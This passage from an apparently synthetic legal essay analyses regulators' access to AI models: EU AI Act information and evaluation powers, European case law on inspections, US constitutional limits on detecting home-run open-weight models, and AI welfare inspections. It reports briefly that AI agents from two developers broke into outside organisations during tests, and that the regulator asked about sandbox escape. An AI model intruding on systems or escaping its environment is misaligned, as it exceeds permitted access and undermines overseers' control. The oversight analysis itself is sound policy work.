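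The Commission has already used this power. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, but under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

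The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

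The requests have exposed a dispute about the Act's scope. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that its research exemption places testing outside the Act. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes. The Commission's best reply is that developers of the most powerful models must also reduce risks that stem from their "development". That reply is persuasive if the agent ran on a model already on sale. If the model was unreleased, the lawyers' reading of the text is better, and the AI Office may have to rely on the developer's cooperation.

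### Access to the model itself

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It can also do so to investigate risks that a very capable model poses across the EU, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then request access through an interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

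Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the rules for carrying it out do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the kinds of access that an order may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs
- any access that the developer's own employees have.

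The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the order must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The developer may not leave in place any restriction that would seriously hamper the tests. That should let the AI Office ask for a version of the model without the usual refusals and filters. The right to retrain a copy is less certain, because the regulation doesn't mention retraining, but the Commission may ask for the same access as the developer's engineers, who can normally retrain its models.

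The Commission seems to have acted within its powers when it added weights. A developer might object that implementing rules may fill in the details of a law but not extend it. But "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase, and Parliament and the governments would hardly have included source code if they had meant to stop inspectors from looking inside the model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must check their security arrangements and consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who isn't independent.

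No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public. Staffing may be one constraint, since 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because developers still decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose those decisions.

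### Source code and visits to offices

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. National regulators supervise most systems. Article 74 gives these regulators full access, remotely if appropriate, to the documentation and the training and testing data of systems the Act calls high-risk, which include many used in hiring and education.

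*Article 74* of the AI Act, in its thirteenth paragraph, lets market surveillance authorities get source code only if they need it to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and only after they have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient.

Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but for now regulators can do little with it. In July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left Articles 74, 78, 91 and 92 unchanged but delayed most of the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until then, a regulator has no requirements in force to check the source code against.

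The same amendments gave the AI Office a new power to inspect companies on site. It alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. In these cases, its officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff, and seal rooms during the visit. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. The National Law Review compares the new powers to those of European competition regulators.

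The power to visit covers AI systems but not models as such. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider intended this use or failed to take reasonable precautions. Officials could now enter a developer's Dublin office to check whether its image generator breaks the ban. They couldn't use the visit as a pretext for testing whether the underlying model can design a weapon. That test would require Article 92, which gives deep access to the model but no express right to enter the building.

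Most of the big developers' data centres are outside the EU, where the AI Office can't send inspectors without the host government's agreement. The Office can still order a developer to provide remote access and fine the developer for refusing.

### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and do their job. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts.

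A Commission employee or expert who leaked a developer's secrets would also breach the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy, which continues after the job ends. The AI Office's safest way to comply with Article 78 would often be to run its tests on the developer's own machines.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU had a similar system for social media before it had one for AI. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, Commission officials can enter such a company's premises with auditors and technical experts, copy records, and require staff to explain its algorithms and how it handles data. This combination of entry and explanation gives officials more direct access to a working algorithm than Article 92 of the AI Act does.

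Article 40 gives approved researchers outside government access to some of the same internal platform data, so that they can study risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. A platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way for the researchers to get what they need. The AI Act contains no such right, so an academic who wants to examine a model's weights must persuade the developer or be appointed by the Commission.

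These powers cover AI only where it forms part of a large platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over manipulated sexual images made with its Grok chatbot. Officials couldn't simply reuse their files from that case to enforce the AI Act, because information gathered under either law may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees, according to the introduction to the July amendments.

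### Business premises under Article 8

Inspection powers this wide have to respect Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 2002 that the "home" protected by Article 8 can include a company's offices.

*Société Colas Est v. France* arose from inspections in November 1985, when French officials investigating collusion over road-building contracts entered the offices of 56 companies on the same day and took thousands of documents. No judge had approved the visits. The law let the officials decide whether to inspect, how often, for how long and how widely. France argued that states have more freedom to intrude on business premises than on homes. The court was willing to assume that, but still found a violation, because nothing in the law protected the companies against abuse. By then France had changed its law to require a judge's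 permission.

*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) is the closest precedent for AI, because it concerned a demand for a whole server. Three companies kept their files on the server, and tax officials auditing one of them asked for a complete copy, including employees' private emails and the other companies' data. The audited company offered access to the server but refused to supply the copy. As a compromise, it handed over a backup tape, which the officials sealed pending the companies' complaint.

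The Strasbourg court found by five votes to two that Norway had not violated Article 8, although no judge had approved the demand in advance. The companies had mixed their files together, and tax officials didn't have to accept the audited company's word about which were relevant. The companies had notice and could complain before anyone read the tape, and the officials had to destroy their copy after the audit. If the companies had refused, they would have faced administrative penalties, not a forced search.

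In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), thirteen applicants, nearly all of them companies, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that tax officials had entered their premises and copied or taken their accounts. Italian law let the officials do this without explaining why they had chosen a particular business or what they needed from it. A company couldn't get a court to review the inspection promptly and effectively. The European Court ruled for them, finding that the officials had almost unlimited discretion. It told Italy to define when officials may inspect, require them to give reasons, and provide effective review by a court.

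The important difference between the Norwegian and Italian cases was the safeguards. Norway copied a server, which contains far more private information than a set of accounts, but it won because it limited what officials could do with the copy and gave the companies a way to object in time. Lawmakers who want AI inspectors to have broad technical access should therefore work at least as hard on procedure as on the list of what inspectors may see.

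### Surprise inspections in EU law

The EU has not joined the Convention, so a developer can't take the Commission to the Strasbourg court. But Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same interests, and the EU's Court of Justice must interpret it as giving at least as much protection as Article 8 of the Convention.

*Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015) concerned three inspections of the German railway company in 2011. The Commission ordered the first because it suspected the company of giving its own subsidiaries unfair discounts on electricity for trains. Before that inspection, the Commission told its inspectors about a separate complaint involving a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The inspectors found documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered two more inspections to follow them up.

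The railway argued that the Commission should have had a judge's permission for all three inspections. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a company can challenge an inspection afterwards in a court that fully examines the law and the facts. But the Court annulled the second and third inspection decisions. Inspectors may act on evidence they find by chance, but the Commission had briefed them beforehand to look for something that its written decision didn't mention.

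Under the same reasoning, the AI Office could not order a test of a model's hacking ability while secretly telling its experts to look for pirated books in the training data. If it suspects problems in both areas, it has to include both in its decision.

In *Nexans v. Commission* (2020), the court ruled that officials inspecting a French cable maker had been allowed to copy computer data, seal the copies in envelopes and finish reading them in Brussels. It reasoned that going through large amounts of data at the company's office could disrupt its work for longer. The company's lawyers were present in Brussels when the officials opened the envelopes and searched the data. By analogy, inspectors might take an encrypted copy of a model to a secure laboratory, but they would need a better reason than convenience, because losing a copy of the weights would do far more damage than losing a copy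 of old emails.

In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the question of prior approval. Portugal's competition authority had seized business emails from several companies with permission from a prosecutor rather than a judge. According to the Court's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), EU law allows such seizures without a court's prior permission. National law must still strictly limit the authority's powers and provide safeguards against abuse, in particular effective review by a court afterwards.

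The companies had a serious argument based on *Landeck* (2024), a case about a mobile phone that Austrian police had tried to unlock. The same court held there that, except in unusual circumstances, criminal investigators need prior approval from a court or independent body to access personal data on a phone. VBB's *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas* (2025) explains that the court reopened the Portuguese cases to consider whether this rule also covered work emails, which contain personal data too. It decided that the rule does not apply to competition inspections. But the new ruling gives extra protection to data on personal devices, according to Macfarlanes' *CJEU confirms competition authorities’ information-gathering powers*, so an official who found an engineer's work messages on the engineer's own phone would have to take more care.

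EU courts also expect companies not to interfere with evidence. In 2014 the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that two Czech companies had obstructed an inspection by failing to block an email account and diverting incoming messages. The Commission didn't have to prove that any document had disappeared, according to WiredGov's *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers*. A court that followed this reasoning would probably also find obstruction if a developer replaced a model with a more restrained one while inspectors were preparing their tests.

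### Would a judge have to approve white-box access?

In a hypothetical case, a developer has answered an Article 91 request about a released model's hacking ability. The AI Office finds the answers incomplete and orders the developer to give two experts a month's access to the weights on the developer's own servers.

A court would probably treat the Commission's demand for the model weights as an interference with the developer's rights, as the Strasbourg court did with the demand for the Norwegian server. Arguing that nobody will enter the developer's building and that the weights aren't correspondence would help the Commission more than the developer, because both points make the intrusion look smaller.

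The AI Office has a clear legal basis in Article 92. Its discretion is narrower than that of the Italian tax officials, since it must consult the board, give reasons and say exactly what access it wants. Its power to investigate risks is more open to legal challenge, because it can start such an investigation without suspecting a breach and there is no upper limit on the access it can request. An order that cited only "systemic risk" and demanded everything an employee can see would look too much like the Italian inspections. An order would be much easier to defend if it named the ability being tested and explained why questioning the model wasn't enough.

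Prior approval by a judge is probably unnecessary. Both European courts have accepted review after the inspection for business data, and the AI Office can't take the weights by force under Article 92. It can only fine a developer that refuses, or restrict the model's availability on the EU market. Officials do need a judge's approval to enter an office under the 2026 amendments if national law requires it. The judge may check only that any force the officials plan to use is "neither arbitrary nor excessive". The judge may ask why they suspect a breach, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary.

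Court review after an inspection can adequately replace a warrant only if the court examines the reasons for the inspection. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), officials inspected a bakery company without a warrant and fined it for obstructing them. Czech courts reviewed the fine but not whether the inspection had been justified, and the Strasbourg court found a violation. A developer fined for refusing access should therefore be able to have the EU's courts review the access order as well as the fine.

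The remedy is slow, however. Deutsche Bahn won its case more than four years after the first inspection. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's order, so a developer worried about its weights would have to ask the court for an urgent suspension and show that it faced serious harm that couldn't be put right later. The court might agree if inspectors wanted to take a copy of the weights out of the building, but probably wouldn't if they wanted to run supervised tests on the developer's own servers.

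The implementing regulation lets the Commission tell the developer to switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the tests. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but it could make later review much less useful, because without a record a court can't tell whether the inspectors kept to the order. In *Nexans*, by contrast, the company's lawyers could watch the inspectors. The AI Office could solve the problem by keeping its own tamper-proof log and giving it to the court if there is a dispute.

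The case for prior approval is stronger if access to the computers that host a model could expose users' chats as well as the weights. Millions of chats are more like the contents of the phone in *Landeck* than a company's business emails. The users wouldn't know about the inspection, so they couldn't ask a court to review it afterwards. EU law doesn't clearly require a judge's approval for such access outside criminal investigations, but the AI Office would be wise to get independent approval before accessing chats, in addition to meeting its GDPR duties.

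### The difference from American law

American law brings in a neutral decision-maker earlier than EU law does. Unless its industry is closely regulated, an American company can usually insist on a warrant before inspectors enter, and *Patel* entitles it to a neutral review before any penalty. In the EU, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, but the Commission itself considers the answer, and judges become involved only if the developer sues. EU officials have a legal right to examine a released model's weights even if the developer objects, which no American agency clearly has. American officials may have more access to unreleased models, since they already test them by agreement and the AI Act may not cover them at all.

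## Models run at home

European inspection powers over AI models, like most American proposals, apply to companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home usually has no licence that a regulator could revoke. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on other users. In the United States, no statute gives officials a specific power to inspect a home AI system, and the Constitution protects homes from searches more strongly than any other place.

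### Why the home has the strongest protection

In *Camara*, the Supreme Court let officials get a warrant to inspect a home without suspecting the tenant, partly because a housing inspection is impersonal. Examining a personal computer is far more personal, as the Court recognised for phones in *Riley*. An AI agency would also struggle to find neutral criteria for choosing which homes to search. A housing inspector can choose a street by the age of its buildings, but nothing about a street suggests that its residents run AI models. A court would therefore probably refuse the agency an administrative warrant to search homes, even if Congress had authorised one.

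Officials can also search a home without entering it. In 1991 a federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Oregon. The agent pointed a thermal imager at the house from a parked car and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search. The dissenters thought the agent had only drawn an inference from heat on the outside of the house. The majority answered that in a home "all details are intimate details", including how warm somebody keeps the garage.

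Computers running AI models also give off heat, so an official who scanned houses for it with a thermal camera would need a warrant under *Kyllo*. But the ruling covers devices that are "not in general public use", and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. The Court didn't say whether officials would still need a warrant once a device becomes common.

### What people may possess at home

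In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), federal and state agents had a warrant to search Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found almost none, but they did find three reels of film in a desk drawer. They watched the films for about 50 minutes on Stanley's projector, then arrested him for possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that the First Amendment does not let a state punish people for reading or watching material at home merely because it is obscene, even if the state can ban its sale.

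Georgia had argued that obscene films might lead to sexual violence. The Court replied that a state could not ban possession of them for that reason, just as it could not ban chemistry books because a reader might distil illegal spirits. An owner of an open-weight model would rely heavily on that comparison, since a model that answers questions about chemistry serves much the same purpose as a chemistry book.

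The Court said in a footnote to *Stanley* that governments can still punish possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods, and that there may be compelling reasons to punish possession of some printed material, such as defence secrets that could harm the country. *Stanley* also doesn't protect child pornography, and the Court upheld a ban on possessing it at home in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). A right to keep something at home doesn't include a right to obtain it. In *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels* (1973), the Court let Congress ban the import of obscene films even for private viewing.

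Congress could therefore restrict the distribution of weights more easily than their possession. It could probably also ban possession of a model that tests show can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or one that can break into computers by itself, because such a model is as much a tool as a text. A ban on owning any highly capable model would be much harder to reconcile with the passage about chemistry books.

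*Stanley* limits what a government can make a crime, but it doesn't bar valid searches of a home. The agents had entered Stanley's house lawfully. Three justices would have overturned the conviction on the narrower ground that a warrant for gambling records did not let the agents seize films.

### What hardware a capable model needs

Whether officials could find a home system depends largely on its size. The main constraint is memory, because the computer has to hold the model's weights while running it. Users usually compress the weights to about four bits each, which lowers quality somewhat. CraftRigs, a hobbyist site, lists a compressed size of 65.4 gigabytes (GB) for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, or about 0.6 GB per billion parameters. The table applies the same ratio to a smaller model and a much larger one. It leaves out the extra memory needed to work on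 long documents.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for compressed weights | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | About 16 GB | One high-end gaming card |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 65 GB | A high-memory Mac, or a PC that runs it slowly |
| MiniMax-M4 | 2.74 trillion | About 1,640 GB | 21 data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It gained popularity faster than any earlier model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a slightly older model of similar size, runs in just 16 GB of memory, according to ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026).

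Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that someone with one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models at home that were as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it warns that the real delay may be longer because developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

The largest open models are harder to run at home. The Chinese company MiniMax announced MiniMax-M4 in December 2026, and Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reports that the model uses only 66 billion of its parameters at a time. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Twenty-one data-centre chips to hold the weights would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and draw about 15 kilowatts. An owner could instead keep the weights in the ordinary memory of a single large server. This would use far less power, but the server would have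 to read about 40 GB for each word fragment, so it might produce ten fragments a second at best.

### Electricity records

A home computer that runs constantly shows up on the electricity meter. The main case on smart-meter records is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The Illinois city's public utility installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. Residents couldn't opt out. Because appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, the readings could show when people slept, ate or went out.

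The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the meter readings was a search, because they revealed at least as much as the thermal imager in *Kyllo*. It doubted that the third-party doctrine could apply to people who had no real choice about sharing the data. But it found the search reasonable without a warrant because the utility's staff collected the readings to run the grid, nobody entered the homes, and the city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that it might decide differently if the meters took readings more often or if police could get the data more easily.

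Franklin (2021) argues that the court played down how much the readings reveal. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, points out that the court relied on *Kyllo*'s exception for devices in general public use, so its finding that there was a search might no longer hold as smart meters spread. *Chatrie* makes that less likely to matter, since it protects revealing data regardless of how common the technology is.

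An AI agency's programme to find home servers from meter readings would lack most of the features that made Naperville's programme reasonable. The agency would be collecting the data to find people and possibly prosecute them. Monthly totals from older meters have less protection. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit let police obtain a household's power records without a warrant.

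For more than a decade, Sacramento's utility searched the meter data of all 650,000 customers for police who were looking for cannabis growers, and passed on more than 33,000 tips. A California court ordered an end to the programme under a state privacy statute but rejected a claim under the state constitution. According to EFF, which represented the plaintiffs, the court reasoned that searching everyone's data without evidence of a particular crime is not an investigation.

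The numbers also make meter data a poor way to find AI. A top gaming card draws up to 575 watts. Two hours of use takes

$$0.575 \text{ kW} \times 2 \text{ h} = 1.15 \text{ kWh},$$

which is less than many tumble dryers use for one load. Running all day, the card would use 13.8 kWh, nearly half as much as an average American household. A neighbour who played video games on the same card would produce a similar reading. The 21-chip system would use roughly 350 kWh a day and stand out clearly, but so would a cryptocurrency miner or an indoor farm.

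### Chip sales, internet traffic and informants

Officials could also ask shops for the names of people who had bought powerful chips. Under *Miller*, a shop's sales records probably have no Fourth Amendment protection, although *Chatrie* makes that less certain. An agency with statutory authority could subpoena those records, but most buyers of gaming cards would be gamers. A register of data-centre chips would be shorter and more useful, and sellers could record the buyers much as banks record large cash deposits.

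Chips could also transmit their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that companies export. Extending that requirement to chips in American homes would raise a serious constitutional problem. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents followed a radio beeper hidden in a can of ether. The Supreme Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a house was a search, even though it revealed only that the can was there. A chip's location signal would likewise reveal only where the chip was, not whether it was running an AI model or a game.

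Internet traffic is easier for officials to obtain but reveals little about a model that runs locally. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), the Ninth Circuit applied *Smith*'s rule on dialled numbers to the internet addresses a person visits and the amount of data they send and receive. Such records might show that a household had downloaded a 16 GB file from Hugging Face. After that, the owner can disconnect the computer and keep using the model, or pass a copy to a friend on a memory stick. An agent that attacked other computers would create more traffic, and its victims could help investigators trace it.

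The remaining source of evidence is people who have seen the system. The magistrate in *Kyllo* relied on informants' tips and utility bills as well as the heat scan. A repair technician who finds plans for an attack can report them under the private search doctrine. A flatmate can let police into shared rooms unless another resident is at the door and objects, as the Supreme Court held in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006). The Fourth Circuit held in *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001) that someone who shares a computer can't consent to a search of another user's password-protected files without knowing the password. Informants are probably the most useful source because they can say what someone is doing with a model, not just that they own a fast computer.

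### What a criminal warrant would require

If the owner refused to cooperate, police would normally need a criminal warrant, and therefore evidence of a crime. No federal law makes it a crime simply to possess a powerful open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Police would therefore need evidence of some other crime, such as breaking into computers, developing a biological weapon or possessing stolen trade secrets.

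They would also need probable cause to connect that offence with the house. A large download, an expensive graphics card and a high electricity bill wouldn't be enough, because all of them are lawful and common. If an informant had seen the owner training a model on methods for spreading a pathogen, those facts could help confirm the informant's account.

The warrant must then describe what the police may search for. This is difficult with computers, because evidence may be anywhere on a disk, under any name. Federal rules let agents seize or copy the whole disk and sort through it later, which exposes much unrelated material. In *United States v. Carey* (1999), a detective searching a computer for evidence of drug dealing came across a child abuse image, then opened many similar files. The Tenth Circuit held that the detective had gone beyond the warrant. In *United States v. Comprehensive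 Drug Testing* (2010), investigators had a warrant for the drug tests of ten baseball players but also took the results of many others. The Ninth Circuit upheld orders to return the others' results.

A search for a model could be narrower than most computer searches. Weights are among the largest files on a home computer, and agents could check their fingerprint against a stolen model's without opening any letters or photographs. The agents would have to look further if the owner had retrained the model, or if they wanted evidence of how somebody had used it. The warrant application should then name the kinds of file and the period the search covers. It should also ask for permission to run the model, because a judge who approves the seizure of a file may not have considered what agents could learn by prompting the model.

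### Forcing the owner to unlock the computer

A warrant lets agents take an encrypted computer but may not help them read it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. It covers communication but not physical evidence, so police can take a suspect's blood or fingerprints.

Under *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Fifth Amendment doesn't protect the contents of papers that somebody wrote voluntarily. But handing them over confirms that they exist and that the person has them, which can count as protected testimony. That protection disappears if the government already knows those facts, which makes them a "foregone conclusion".

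State supreme courts disagree about when a suspect can be ordered to unlock a device with a passcode. Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed such orders if prosecutors can already show that the suspect knows the code. Indiana asks whether the government already knows what files are on the device, which is much harder to show. Pennsylvania has refused to allow orders for passwords on either ground. Federal appeals courts have also differed about fingerprints. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let police use a man's thumb to unlock a phone, while in 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that making a suspect unlock one with his thumb violated the Fifth Amendment.

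Even a valid order may not get an encrypted drive unlocked. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent more than four years in jail for contempt because he would not decrypt two hard drives. In 2020 the Third Circuit ordered his release, holding that the law allowed only 18 months. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for an encryption key is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, or five in national security cases.

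American officials who care more about safety than punishment can also compel a model's owner to testify by granting immunity, which means promising not to use the testimony, or anything it leads to, against the owner. They could then learn what the model does and perhaps remove it if it is dangerous, but prosecuting the owner would become very difficult. Companies can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination at all. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), even the owner of a one-person corporation must hand over its records.

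### Businesses run from home

A licence can weaken a home's protection against searches. The Buckeye Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, describes Kansas's rules for a couple who trained and boarded dogs on their property. The couple had to be available for an unannounced inspection within 30 minutes or pay a $200 fee. They could lose their licence after three failed attempts, and refusing an inspection was a crime. The Institute argues that a home keeps its full protection even when somebody works there. It cites the English cases that inspired the Fourth Amendment, in which officials had searched the homes of writers and printers for personal and professional papers.

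History supports that argument, but courts haven't completely accepted it. In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the Ninth Circuit allowed California to inspect home day cares without a warrant, but not to search them at whatever time of day or night it chose. In the Kansas case, *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit revived the couple's Fourth Amendment claim after a lower court had dismissed it.

If Congress licensed companies that sell access to powerful models, someone who ran such a service from a garage might have to admit inspectors during business hours. Inspectors should be able to examine the server that customers use, but not the family laptop. A hobbyist who sold nothing would need no licence and keep the ordinary protection of a home.

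### Do home computers make inspection futile?

Critics of inspection can argue that it achieves little if anyone can download a comparable model and run it where inspectors can't see it. The Hugging Face report puts leading open models only two to five months behind closed ones with similar scores, and Mozilla estimates about four months. Ansari counts home computers as a gap in methods that work through commercial providers, and cites an argument that capable open-weight models have made control through large cloud companies partly obsolete.

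The objection about privacy in the home has less force when officials want to test what a published model can do, because they can do so without entering anybody's home. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, they can download the same weights and test them in a government laboratory. Officials can also act before publication, when a single developer holds the weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are much easier to find than one gaming card.

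Large operators matter too, because many people can't or don't run the biggest models themselves. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of Hugging Face downloads, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but they suggest that most demand for very large models goes to companies that host them. An attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies of an agent at once would also need far more hardware than a house normally contains.

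The reply is weakest when the developer is abroad. Chinese companies make most of the popular open models, and an American inspector can't require them to submit a model before they publish it. Restrictions on hosts and chips can slow the use of such a model but can't remove the copies people already have. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a dangerous ability reaches models that run on a gaming graphics card roughly 6 to 12 months after it appears in the best models. Inspecting the leading developers gives officials a chance to use that time to repair vulnerable software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies. Officials can't learn from those inspections how a particular person has retrained a model at home, what that person uses it for or, if AI systems can be harmed, how that person treats it.

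## Inspecting for the welfare of AI systems

A welfare inspection would look for harm that people do to a model. Inspectors enforce duties, but at present nobody seems to owe an AI system a legal duty for its own sake. This obstacle arises before any question of privacy law.

### No legal duty to enforce

No country appears to have made it an offence to mistreat an AI system. The EU's AI Act, the most detailed AI law anywhere, contains nothing on the welfare or moral status of AI systems, as Busterna notes in *AI Welfare and the Law*, an essay published by Temple University's law school. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", but the purpose was to settle who pays for the damage robots cause, and the Commission didn't take up the idea.

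Some American states have legislated in the opposite direction. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient.

The Idaho and Utah laws that deny personhood to AI systems would still allow a legislature to protect those systems. Both laws also deny personhood to animals, and both states punish cruelty to animals. Ohio's bill would be a bigger obstacle, because a court could hardly find cruelty to something that state law declares unable to feel.

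If hosts have no legal duty concerning AI welfare, officials have no statute to inspect under and no crime to cite in a warrant application, so a host could turn a welfare inspector away.

The closest thing to a ban on mistreating AI systems is a company's terms of use. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The rule covers only extreme cases and excludes ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

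Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who sends inputs to its products, including people who use its models through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* explains that the company monitors use and can warn, suspend or ban people who break the policy. Because Anthropic does this for its own reasons, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. But the Stored Communications Act wouldn't let it give a cruel user's chats to an official as evidence of a crime, because cruelty to a model isn't a crime. The policy also doesn't cover people who run another developer's open-weight model at home.

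Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks the effort is a mistake and argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That second argument is about what models learn in training, and an inspector could examine a model without telling it anything. But developers train models on internet text, so later models would probably learn about any welfare law Congress passed.

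### Policing private computers

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes the most direct case for welfare inspections. Bostrom and Shulman believe that the right kind of computer program could be conscious. If so, someone could create such a mind on a private computer, then imprison and torment it without any outsider knowing. They conclude that society "needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware" that can hold such minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services.

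Bostrom and Shulman offer these ideas very tentatively, without endorsing them. They also give reasons for monitoring besides cruelty, such as catching dangerous AIs or thieves who copy a digital mind, a crime they liken to kidnapping. Their most far-reaching suggestion is that regulators might have to monitor what an AI thinks as well as what people do to it, because an AI could create other minds within its own thoughts and abuse them ("mind crime").

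*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds would be cheap to copy and, on fast enough hardware, could think thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through about ten days in the 15 minutes an official might need to get a warrant. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, an annual inspection would be nearly useless, and even a prompt one could come very late.

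The obvious objection is that such inspections would require extraordinary surveillance. If home computers could hold such minds, officials would have to watch home computers, which also hold their owners' letters, photographs and medical records. A government could easily use that power against its opponents. People can already torture animals in secret, and nobody proposes putting cameras in every home to stop them. The best answer is that someone might design a digital mind to suffer far more than any animal can, and run thousands of copies. The possible harm is therefore much larger, though the surveillance would be just as intrusive.

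Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access to the computer. It would report only whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

American courts would probably still call an automated inspection a search, however little the inspector reported, and sending the inspector into every computer in the country would closely resemble a general warrant. Publishing its code might not reassure people much, since a program able to recognise suffering would presumably be a trained model, and researchers can't yet predict how such a model will behave by reading its weights. An automated inspector would be more useful for carrying out a warrant for one particular machine, where it could spare the owner much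 embarrassment.

### Rabbits and dog kennels

For decades, officials have inspected businesses to protect animals, and courts have had to decide when those officials need a warrant. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers animals in research, exhibition and parts of the pet trade. The Department of Agriculture's inspection service enforces it mainly through unannounced visits to every licensed or registered facility, according to USDA APHIS's *Compliance Inspections* (2002).

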